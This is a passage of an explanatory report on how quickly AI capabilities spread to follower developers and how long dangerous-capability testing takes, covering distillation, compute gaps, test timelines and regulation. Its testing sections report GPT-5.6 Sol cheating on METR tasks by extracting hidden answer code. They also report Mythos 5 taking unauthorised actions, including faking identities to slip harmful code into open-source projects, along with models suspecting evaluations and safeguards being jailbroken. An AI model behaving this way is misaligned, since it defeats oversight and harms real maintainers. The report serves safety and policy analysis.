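| 3 months (training run only) | 2 months | 1 to 3 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 to 6 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | 4 to 9 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 to 12 months |

The last column uses the range that held for about half of Mansfield's products.

A development time of six to ten months is believable, and it would give the four-to-seven-month lag that researchers have measured for open-weight models. But this match is weak support for the ratio, because the table includes almost any lag from one month to a year, and changing the follower's start date would widen that range further.

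The calculation is more useful as an explanation. AI leads could be much shorter than industrial ones simply because models take months rather than years to develop, even if copying a model takes as large a share of the original development time as copying any other product.

### How followers catch up

The ratio fits closed rivals poorly. They matched the leading models of late 2025 and early 2026 in 23 to 126 days, with a median of 96. A three-month training run would not fit into 23 days, and even 96 days would leave less than a week for everything else, including working out how the new model was made. Some of these rivals may have improved a model they had already trained, which is quicker. Either way, they had done most of the work before the leader's release, as drug companies had when two similar drugs won approval a few months apart.

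Followers can sometimes rebuild an innovation from public hints. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind described the design only in outline. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team used that outline to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold averaged 80% on the contest's measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

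DeepMind had entered the first AlphaFold in the same contest in 2018, so it developed the successor in at most two years. The academics copied the successor in roughly 30% of that time, less than half of Mansfield's average, but a copy as good as the original would have taken them longer.

A release can also help followers by showing that an approach works. Researchers had long suspected that models would do better if they could reason at length before answering. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that OpenAI's o1 showed this worked at scale, even though the company revealed little about its methods. Competitors then shifted their effort to an approach they knew was feasible, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computation that o1 did, though its figure for o1 is speculative. It also reports a rumour that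 Anthropic had reproduced the approach within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

R1 was only partly a copy of o1. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had already published the learning method it later used for R1. The four months between o1 and R1 are therefore the time a well-prepared follower needed once it knew what to concentrate on.

GPT-3's capabilities spread more slowly, although OpenAI had explained how the model worked in a detailed paper in May 2020. Several companies built comparable closed models over the next two years. But Meta didn't offer the weights of a similar model, OPT-175B, until May 2022, and then only to researchers who applied for them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Few organisations were willing to spend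 that much on a model they would then give away. By the time of o1, many more companies had the money, the chips and a reason to move quickly, so they needed less information to catch up.

Frontier developers now publish much less than they did in 2020. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI shared almost nothing about the architecture, data or training of GPT-4, and conclude that better methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. In the most prominent example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and within five years it was competing with OpenAI for first place.

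Staff moves probably do more to keep the leading companies level with each other than to help poorer followers. Epoch AI finds that researchers move in both directions, and that the richest companies can outbid everyone else. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which is still about twice as much after adjusting for living costs.

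Distillation requires only access to the stronger model's answers. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models using about 800,000 examples. The best scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, not far below R1's 79.8%. The smallest scored only 28.9%, so distillation can't give a small model all of a large one's ability.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing the same with Claude. Arbel and Tokson put the alleged total at more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax's share alone might come to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 25 times what DeepSeek used in its own experiment. These accusations come from a competitor. Arbel and Tokson also note that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, but a model could pick that up from the many ChatGPT answers on the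 web.

Distillation has limits besides the size of the follower's model. Distilled models tend to do better on the tests their developers targeted than on general knowledge. Reasoning over many steps usually also requires reinforcement learning, and the follower has to build its own exercises for that.

Theft could remove nearly the whole lag at once, and the thief could take one of the leader's unreleased models. Arbel and Tokson mention one known breach in which intruders took proprietary data from a major AI company, and think others may have gone undetected. They consider AI companies' data centres easier targets than facilities that hold nuclear secrets.

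Weights can also leak without a break-in. In early 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta started sharing it with approved researchers. There is much less public evidence about theft than about distillation, so it's hard to say how likely theft is. But a thief gets only one model, and would still need chips and skilled people to build the next one.

### What is a tenfold compute gap worth in months?

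Followers usually have less *compute*, the computing power for training and running models. Epoch AI asked how far a follower could make up for a tenfold disadvantage, roughly what many Chinese and open-weight developers face. A method helps only if it improves the follower's efficiency more than the leader's, because if both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

| What the follower does | Effect on a tenfold gap, in Epoch AI's judgement |
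|---|---|
| Invents better methods | Probably no advantage, and possibly a disadvantage |
| Copies the leader's methods | Some help, but probably far too little |
| Trains on the leader's outputs | Narrows the gap several times over, but probably doesn't close it |

Developers invent better methods by running experiments, which use more of their compute than final training runs do. The companies with the most compute invented both the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) and reasoning models. Followers do, however, have a reason to take bigger risks, because they lose less when a run fails.

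Followers can copy leaders, but leaders can also learn from whatever followers publish. Copying also doesn't seem to save followers much research, since MiniMax and Z.ai still use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

Epoch AI's best guess, based on thin evidence, is that distillation gives a severalfold saving. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as much training text. Distillation was only one of the methods its developers used, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Overall, Epoch AI thinks followers probably can't make up the full tenfold gap, though a breakthrough could change that.

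A compute gap can be turned into a rough lag, because training a model to any given level keeps getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together these make 1.8 doublings a year, so the same money goes about 3.6 times as far each year. A follower that relies only on these falling costs reaches the leader's level after

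**Lag in years** = log₂(compute gap) / doublings per year

For a tenfold gap, this is 3.3 / 1.8 years, or about 22 months. The lag falls to about 11 months if distillation saves the follower a factor of three, and to six or seven months if it saves a factor of five.

This estimate is crude because the figure for algorithms comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2022, and the formula assumes that both sides get every improvement at the same time. Even so, a follower with a tenth of the money would be much more than four to seven months behind if it had only waited for prices to fall. Distillation, copying and concentrating a small budget on fewer models probably explain most of the difference.

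### Why the leader still gets there first

Falling costs help the leader as well as its followers. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects. The *access effect* means a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. In their example, training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The *performance effect* means a given budget buys better performance each year.

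Suppose the first model that can break into well-defended networks on its own takes $1 billion of computing to train (an invented figure). If the same money goes about 3.6 times as far each year, the price falls to about $280 million after one year, $79 million after two and $22 million after three. Many more developers can then afford that model. But a company that still spends $1 billion after three years gets a model that would have cost about $45 billion at the start, and it may find a new dangerous capability in that model.

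Watching the few biggest spenders should therefore reveal most new dangers first, but it would do little to stop existing ones from spreading. Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions, particularly in biology. The original AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's computation, so a specialised model that helps design a pathogen could come from a fairly small laboratory. A big developer may also release a model before noticing that it has a dangerous capability.

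Leaders can use their better models for defence, but this helps more in some fields than in others. A stronger model may find software flaws before a weaker one can exploit them. In biology, Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable model would easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model had designed.

The leader's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially with a follower whose spending stays flat. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If their effective compute starts at C₀ and multiplies each year by b for the leader and by a smaller number a for the follower, then after t years the gap on a performance measure P is

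P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

On any measure with an upper limit, this gap eventually closes, because the leader's score nears the limit while the follower's keeps rising. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

The same skill can involve fixed or open-ended tasks. A programmer who wants a model to get a fixed task right will notice less and less difference between the leader and the follower, since no model can do better than 100%. But a programmer who wants to hand over longer and longer tasks will keep noticing a difference. Helping a novice make a known pathogen is closer to a fixed task, while getting past defenders who are also improving is probably closer to an open-ended one.

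However, a closing score gap doesn't imply a shorter lead in months. In this set-up, the follower reaches the level the leader had at time t only at time t × log b / log a. If the leader's effective compute grows ninefold a year and the follower's threefold, the follower always takes twice as long to reach a given level. It reaches the leader's year-one level in year two and the leader's year-three level in year six, so the lead grows from one year to three, even if both models are close to 100% on the test by then. Measured lags haven't grown like this, probably because real followers have also raised their spending.

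### What could make leads longer

Governments can try to widen the compute gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter American chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers by 2028. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has an interest in these policies, and it gives no calculation behind the figure. But the figure isn't absurd, because the rough formula above gives 22 months for a tenfold compute gap without distillation or copying.

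Anthropic's best evidence is an analysis of chip production in which Huawei's output provides only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Its own examples also show how much gets around the existing rules. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. They can do this because American export law covers selling a chip but not renting it from abroad. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this in January 2026, but the Senate hadn't passed it by May.

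Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand. Epoch is much less sure about the years after that.

Developers can also withhold their best models, which stops followers from training on those models' answers. But this doesn't slow rivals that are already working on the same capability, and once a developer announces the capability, everyone knows it is possible. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably caught up with it at attacking simulated networks within seven months. Kimi might have caught up sooner without the restriction, but we can't tell from one case.

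The open-weight lag would grow if fewer developers published their weights, even if their models were just as good. Companies often change their minds about publishing weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that open models were the way forward, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow eventually. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024. Baidu did the opposite, opening its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success with R1. A lead extended this way is fragile, because one capable developer that keeps publishing weights is enough to end it.

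The largest change could come from AI that speeds up the leader's own research. METR (2026) objected in May that an Anthropic risk report left out the possibility of substantial acceleration. In November, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

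The effect on leads depends on who else speeds up. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and AI then doubles the pace of research for one or both companies. The table shows how long the follower takes to match the level the leader reaches a year after the speedup begins.

| Who doubles their pace | Lag |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months |
| Both at once | 3 months |
| The leader now, the follower a year later | 9 months |
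| Only the leader | 18 months |

If everyone speeds up together, leads get shorter, because followers do six months of work in three months. Defenders would then have less time, even though followers had not become better at copying.

Followers can get part of the acceleration by paying for the leader's coding tools. Anthropic complains that Chinese developers already use American models in their own research. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best research models to itself, but it would lose the income from selling them.

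Followers seem to have kept up so far. AISI found in December tests that open-weight models' lag in hacking had stayed about the same since July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was unusually close to the frontier on Raschka's general index. But this period is short, and METR's estimate covers only one company. An advantage from faster research would also take time to build up. In the example where only the leader accelerates, the lag grows by one month every month.

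### Can a lead sustain itself?

If research acceleration keeps feeding on itself, the leader might never lose its lead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the think tank RAND, works out when that would happen between two competing economies that both have AI able to replace human workers. The model tracks the gap in the quality of their AI, x, and the gap in how widely they use it, z. When chips aren't scarce and any initial head start has ended, the gaps change as follows:

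Change in x = λₓx + βz

Change in z = ρx + λ_z z

The two λ terms describe what each gap does on its own. A negative λ means that the gap shrinks as the follower catches up. β is how much the leader learns from wider use, and ρ is how much better AI leads to wider use. The lead fades if both of these conditions hold:

λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ

The lead can therefore last in two ways. If λₓ is positive and large enough, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the quality gap widens by itself. Even if knowledge leaks and λₓ is negative, the gap can grow because the leader learns from its users and gains more users faster than the follower can copy. This happens in one of Sytsma's examples, where both λs are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9. The product of the λs is 0.04, far below βρ, which is 0.81.

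A shortage of chips slows this process, but it can also protect the leader. If the leader spends its extra income on more chips, the follower falls further behind on hardware as well.

In Sytsma's simulations, the lead faded in only about a fifth of cases. That share depends heavily on which values the simulations allowed, so it isn't a forecast. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in more than 60% of runs a quality gap fed its own growth from the start. These runs made up 96% of those in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Even at the fastest rate of fading Sytsma allowed, a quality gap takes over two years to halve. AI developers have been matching individual models in months, so real gaps may fade faster than any in the simulations.

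One reason to think AI leads can't last is that AI companies are bad at keeping knowledge to themselves. Arbel and Tokson argue that when a leader speeds up, its competitors often do too, as happened with o1. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a gap in scores doesn't measure a lead in time, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models were still seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025.

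Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades. They attribute this to factories, huge investments and practical know-how, and argue that AI is different because it spreads through papers, online services and hiring. That is true of AI methods but less so of compute, which depends on those same chip-making machines. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj similarly expect that secrecy and patents won't keep rivals out of AI for long, but that control of computing power, private data and other scarce resources could.

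Self-improving AI is the hardest case for the view that leads always fade. Arbel and Tokson reply that research usually brings diminishing returns, that chips and electricity will become the bottleneck, and that competitors will soon catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. The first two points are reasonable, and Sytsma's model leaves out diminishing returns, since its feedback stays equally strong however far AI has advanced. But competitors won't necessarily catch up once their systems start improving themselves. In the example above, a follower that accelerates a year late ends up nine months behind instead of six, and stays there unless something else helps it.

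Sytsma's account deals with leaks better than Arbel and Tokson's deals with a late start, because Sytsma already assumes that knowledge leaks and considers whether the leader gains faster than it loses. But nobody has measured β or ρ for AI, and the public record so far looks more like steady catching up than a self-reinforcing lead. A self-reinforcing lead might not show up in public data at first. If the leader used its best models for research before releasing them, its real advantage would grow while the lag between releases stayed the same.

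## How long do dangerous-capability tests take?

Most tests of a new model's dangerous capabilities take days or weeks, well under a lead of four to seven months. Trials that measure how much a model helps people take much longer. The largest one in biology took almost eight months from the first laboratory session to the published paper, and developers had released better models by then.

The time a test takes has three parts:

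**Elapsed time** = building the test + running it + checking the results

More computing power mainly shortens the time it takes to run the tests. In AISI's study of short hacking tasks, each model made 350 attempts. Testers with enough computers could start all 350 at once and wait only for the slowest. But someone still has to write the tasks beforehand and check afterwards that the model solved them without cheating.

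| Kind of test | Documented time | What it can settle | What would speed it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | 8 days | Whether a model lacks a skill | More computing |
| Long agent task | 4 days for 122 attempts | Whether a model can finish a long job alone | More computing, down to the length of one attempt |
| Expert red-teaming | Days to months | That a model gives a particular kind of harmful help | More experts |
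| Safeguard test | About 2 weeks | That a safeguard fails | More testers |
| Human trial | 8 weeks, then 6 months to publication | How much a model helps people | More staff to analyse results, but not to do the laboratory work |

### Tests that run on computers

Automated benchmarks are usually the quickest tests, because a program sets the tasks and marks the answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between April 2 and 9, 2026, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

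A low score on a well-run benchmark is fairly good evidence that a model isn't dangerous yet, but a high score is harder to interpret, because a model can answer questions about viruses without being much help to a beginner in a lab.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability. The tasks couldn't provide one, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. More computing power doesn't help much with developing them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

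Long agent tasks, in which a model works alone for hours, don't take much longer to run. AISI ran 122 attempts on two simulated networks with seven models between July 25 and 28, 2026, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they can't split up a single attempt, because each step of an attack depends on the one before.

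Checking the results can be the hard part of testing. METR measures how long software tasks take people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

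| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared to judge that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art.

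A test can also go wrong in ways that delay later ones. In AISI's four days of tests in July, models took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent created fake identities to get harmful code accepted into open-source software that real people maintain. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It responded by pausing its riskiest hacking tests for at least a month while it tightened internet controls, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs such tests. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume.

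### Tests that need experts

In *red-teaming*, specialists try to get a model to do something harmful. They can follow up on a surprising answer, so they may find dangers that nobody has written a benchmark for. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release. Testers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024.

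More experts can cover more subjects at once, but Microsoft used over 70 people to test GPT-5 and the testing still took several weeks. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so the test wasn't independent. In biology, the limit may be the number of people who know enough about dangerous pathogens to recognise good advice from a model and have time to test it.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days for tests that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because automation speeds up existing tests, while the GPT-4 tester was describing capabilities that people had to discover.

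Safeguard tests check whether someone can get past a model's refusals and filters, and they take longer as safeguards improve. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every model they tested, but that it took them 40 times longer than two years earlier. With that increase, safeguards that once took ten minutes to get past would take almost seven hours.

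One successful attack shows that a safeguard has a flaw, but a safeguard that withstands a week of attacks may still have one. Adding testers makes it less likely that a flaw is missed. If the model is closed, the results are useful even after release, because the developer can still fix the safeguard. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards on many different requests, in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

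### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of these tests directly measures how much a model helps a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a randomised trial of laboratory work similar to the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

The study had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and AI models with their safety filters switched off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They had no teachers or written instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

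The participants had five tasks, and the main outcome was how many people completed the three central ones: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Four of the people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of those without them (6.6%).

The models may still have helped a little. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the group without it, and the AI group typically succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

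The trial couldn't support a firmer conclusion because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% would have taken roughly 500 to 600 participants. Participants can work at the same time, so a bigger trial needn't take longer if there is enough laboratory space.

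Laboratory work is hard to shorten because cells grow at their own pace and beginners need time to make mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials might need to run even longer.

The laboratory work took much less time than the wait for the paper, which is dated February 18, 2026, 180 days after the last session and 237 days after the first. Participants had mostly used models such as Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. An open-weight model had also matched o3 on Epoch AI's general scores in January, so anyone who waited for the paper before deciding who should have a model of o3's general ability would have been about a month too late.

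More staff could probably have shortened those 180 days, and researchers can share early results privately with developers and governments. But even if the analysis had been instant, the trial would still have taken eight weeks of laboratory work, plus the time to design it and recruit people.

The result is a poor guide to what newer models can do. Participants struggled with the DNA task partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools make fewer such errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. The more lasting lesson is probably that AI models could beat experts on biology benchmarks while giving beginners little help in a laboratory. Measuring that difference for current models would take another trial.

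### How outdated are the models in academic studies?

Other academic studies have a similar problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of them, it could compare the tested model's ECI score with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper used a model 10.45 points below the best one, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

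At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. Some of the models may have been newer than that, because researchers often choose a smaller, cheaper version of a new model. Only 18% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of the test, so they had to estimate most dates, which makes the timing uncertain. Among 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months of progress.

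Even the lower figure leaves out the time between the test and publication. Readers may not notice how out of date a result is, because many abstracts (about half, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate) draw conclusions about "AI" in general, not about a particular model. A paper reporting that AI can't do something dangerous may be wrong about the model a reader is using, even if it is correct about the model it tested.

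### How long do outside testers get?

Developers can test a model throughout its training, but outside testers usually get access only near the end. Most of the testing periods given here come from miclchen's list, two come from METR's reports, and one comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model |
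|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
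| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

An AI model compiled miclchen's list, and miclchen only spot-checked it. The list also leaves out models with no published testing period, so it may not be typical. Published figures can also seem to disagree. For o3, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR reported three weeks, which are the same if OpenAI counted working days.

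Testing times have risen and fallen rather than steadily declined. METR had about a week with new models in early 2025, three weeks that summer, and two weeks in September 2026. AISI's access to Claude fell from eight days with Opus 4.5 to three with Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic then gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. However, AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 later that autumn.

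Testers with little time have to rely on tests they already have. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop.

Charnock and colleagues argue that longer access to a model would let outsiders design tests for it, fix mistakes and repeat tests that gave surprising results. They expect this to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. But longer access would take up the developer's staff time and could delay the release.

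Outside testers can get more time by starting earlier, though they then test an unfinished model. METR (2026) had written up its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 by September 23, almost seven weeks before the model's release on November 9. With GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results only six days before the release.

Some information from developers can make up for a short test. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR (2026) scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. Reading the scores is much quicker than running the benchmarks, but METR has to trust that Anthropic ran them properly. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used ten days of access to run its own tests of the model on five tasks.

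Outsiders also usually have to wait until an open-weight model's weights are published before they can test it. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its tests of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as done without company involvement. METR published those reports 48 and 44 days after DeepSeek published the weights, too late to affect the release. Outsiders can start sooner if the developer offers the model on its own service before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did for 11 days with Kimi K3.

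### What do the rules require?

The EU has the clearest standard for testing time. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Under the code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and most kinds of evaluation.

None of the testing periods in the table is that long. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it received exactly 20 business days before the release, though it isn't clear whether METR kept access until then. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1.

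The code is vaguer about how closely outsiders can examine a model. It calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues note, doesn't explain what this means in practice. The most limited kind, *black-box access*, lets testers send requests and read the answers. *White-box access* lets them examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it, which can reveal abilities that the answers alone would not.

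The AI Act exempts many open-weight models from some of its duties, but not those that pose systemic risks.

American state law lets developers decide how long to test. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including those from models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

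Companies can be held to their own promises only if those promises are specific. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises tests "as appropriate" can shorten them without clearly breaking its promise.

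The White House also has a voluntary framework under which the government reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risks. The Next Web reports that so far it doesn't cover open-weight models. China, where most of the best open-weight models are made, has its own rules, but Graham Webster of Stanford University notes that they target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

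Britain relies on cooperation too. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said the institute wasn't trying to impose requirements on developers. So when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the institute had to wait.

### Why can a finished test miss a capability?

The model tested may not be the final one. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the early version AISI tested first completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. A later version completed it in six of ten. With only ten attempts per version, luck may explain some of this improvement. But AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what frontier models can do.

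METR tries to allow for such changes by looking ahead. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated the most OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months, and asked whether that would be dangerous. One assessment can then cover several releases, as long as progress stays near the trend. But Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, so a six-month margin would probably have been too small.

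Testers also may not fully draw out a model's abilities with tools, better instructions and more attempts, a process called *elicitation*. In its short hacking tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens. It expects that models would still improve with more, and an attacker with enough money could use more.

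Small disadvantages in a test can add up to a large underestimate of a model's ability. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example in which nine features of a test each limit a model to 90% of its ability. If the losses multiply, the model shows only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what it can do. This isn't an estimate for any actual test, because real losses overlap and one improvement can make up for another. But it shows how users could get much more out of a model after release without any single big discovery. A tester's result is therefore usually a lower limit on a model's ability.

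Some dangerous behaviour appears only in long use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, while Anthropic was monitoring the model in use. Longer testing before release wouldn't fully solve this, because a model can already do damage during internal use.

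Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. A model that suspects a test could behave well in it and differently elsewhere, or fail on purpose to hide a dangerous skill. AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 did either.

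Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion inside the model. An evaluator judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of Anthropic's test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to discount a good result.

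More testing time wouldn't be enough without deeper access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need white-box access, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see, but METR warns that later models that seem to behave better may only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't rule that out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

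METR has tried assessments with more access, and they take longer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered four weeks, ending on March 16, and METR published the report nine weeks later. During those nine weeks, Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

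## What has releasing a model in stages achieved?

A developer that needs more time for tests or repairs can start by giving a model to only a few people. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Mythos Preview in 2026. OpenAI mostly used the time to study how dangerous its model was. Anthropic already thought its model was dangerous and wanted software companies to fix their products before anyone else had a similar model.

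### GPT-2, February to November 2019

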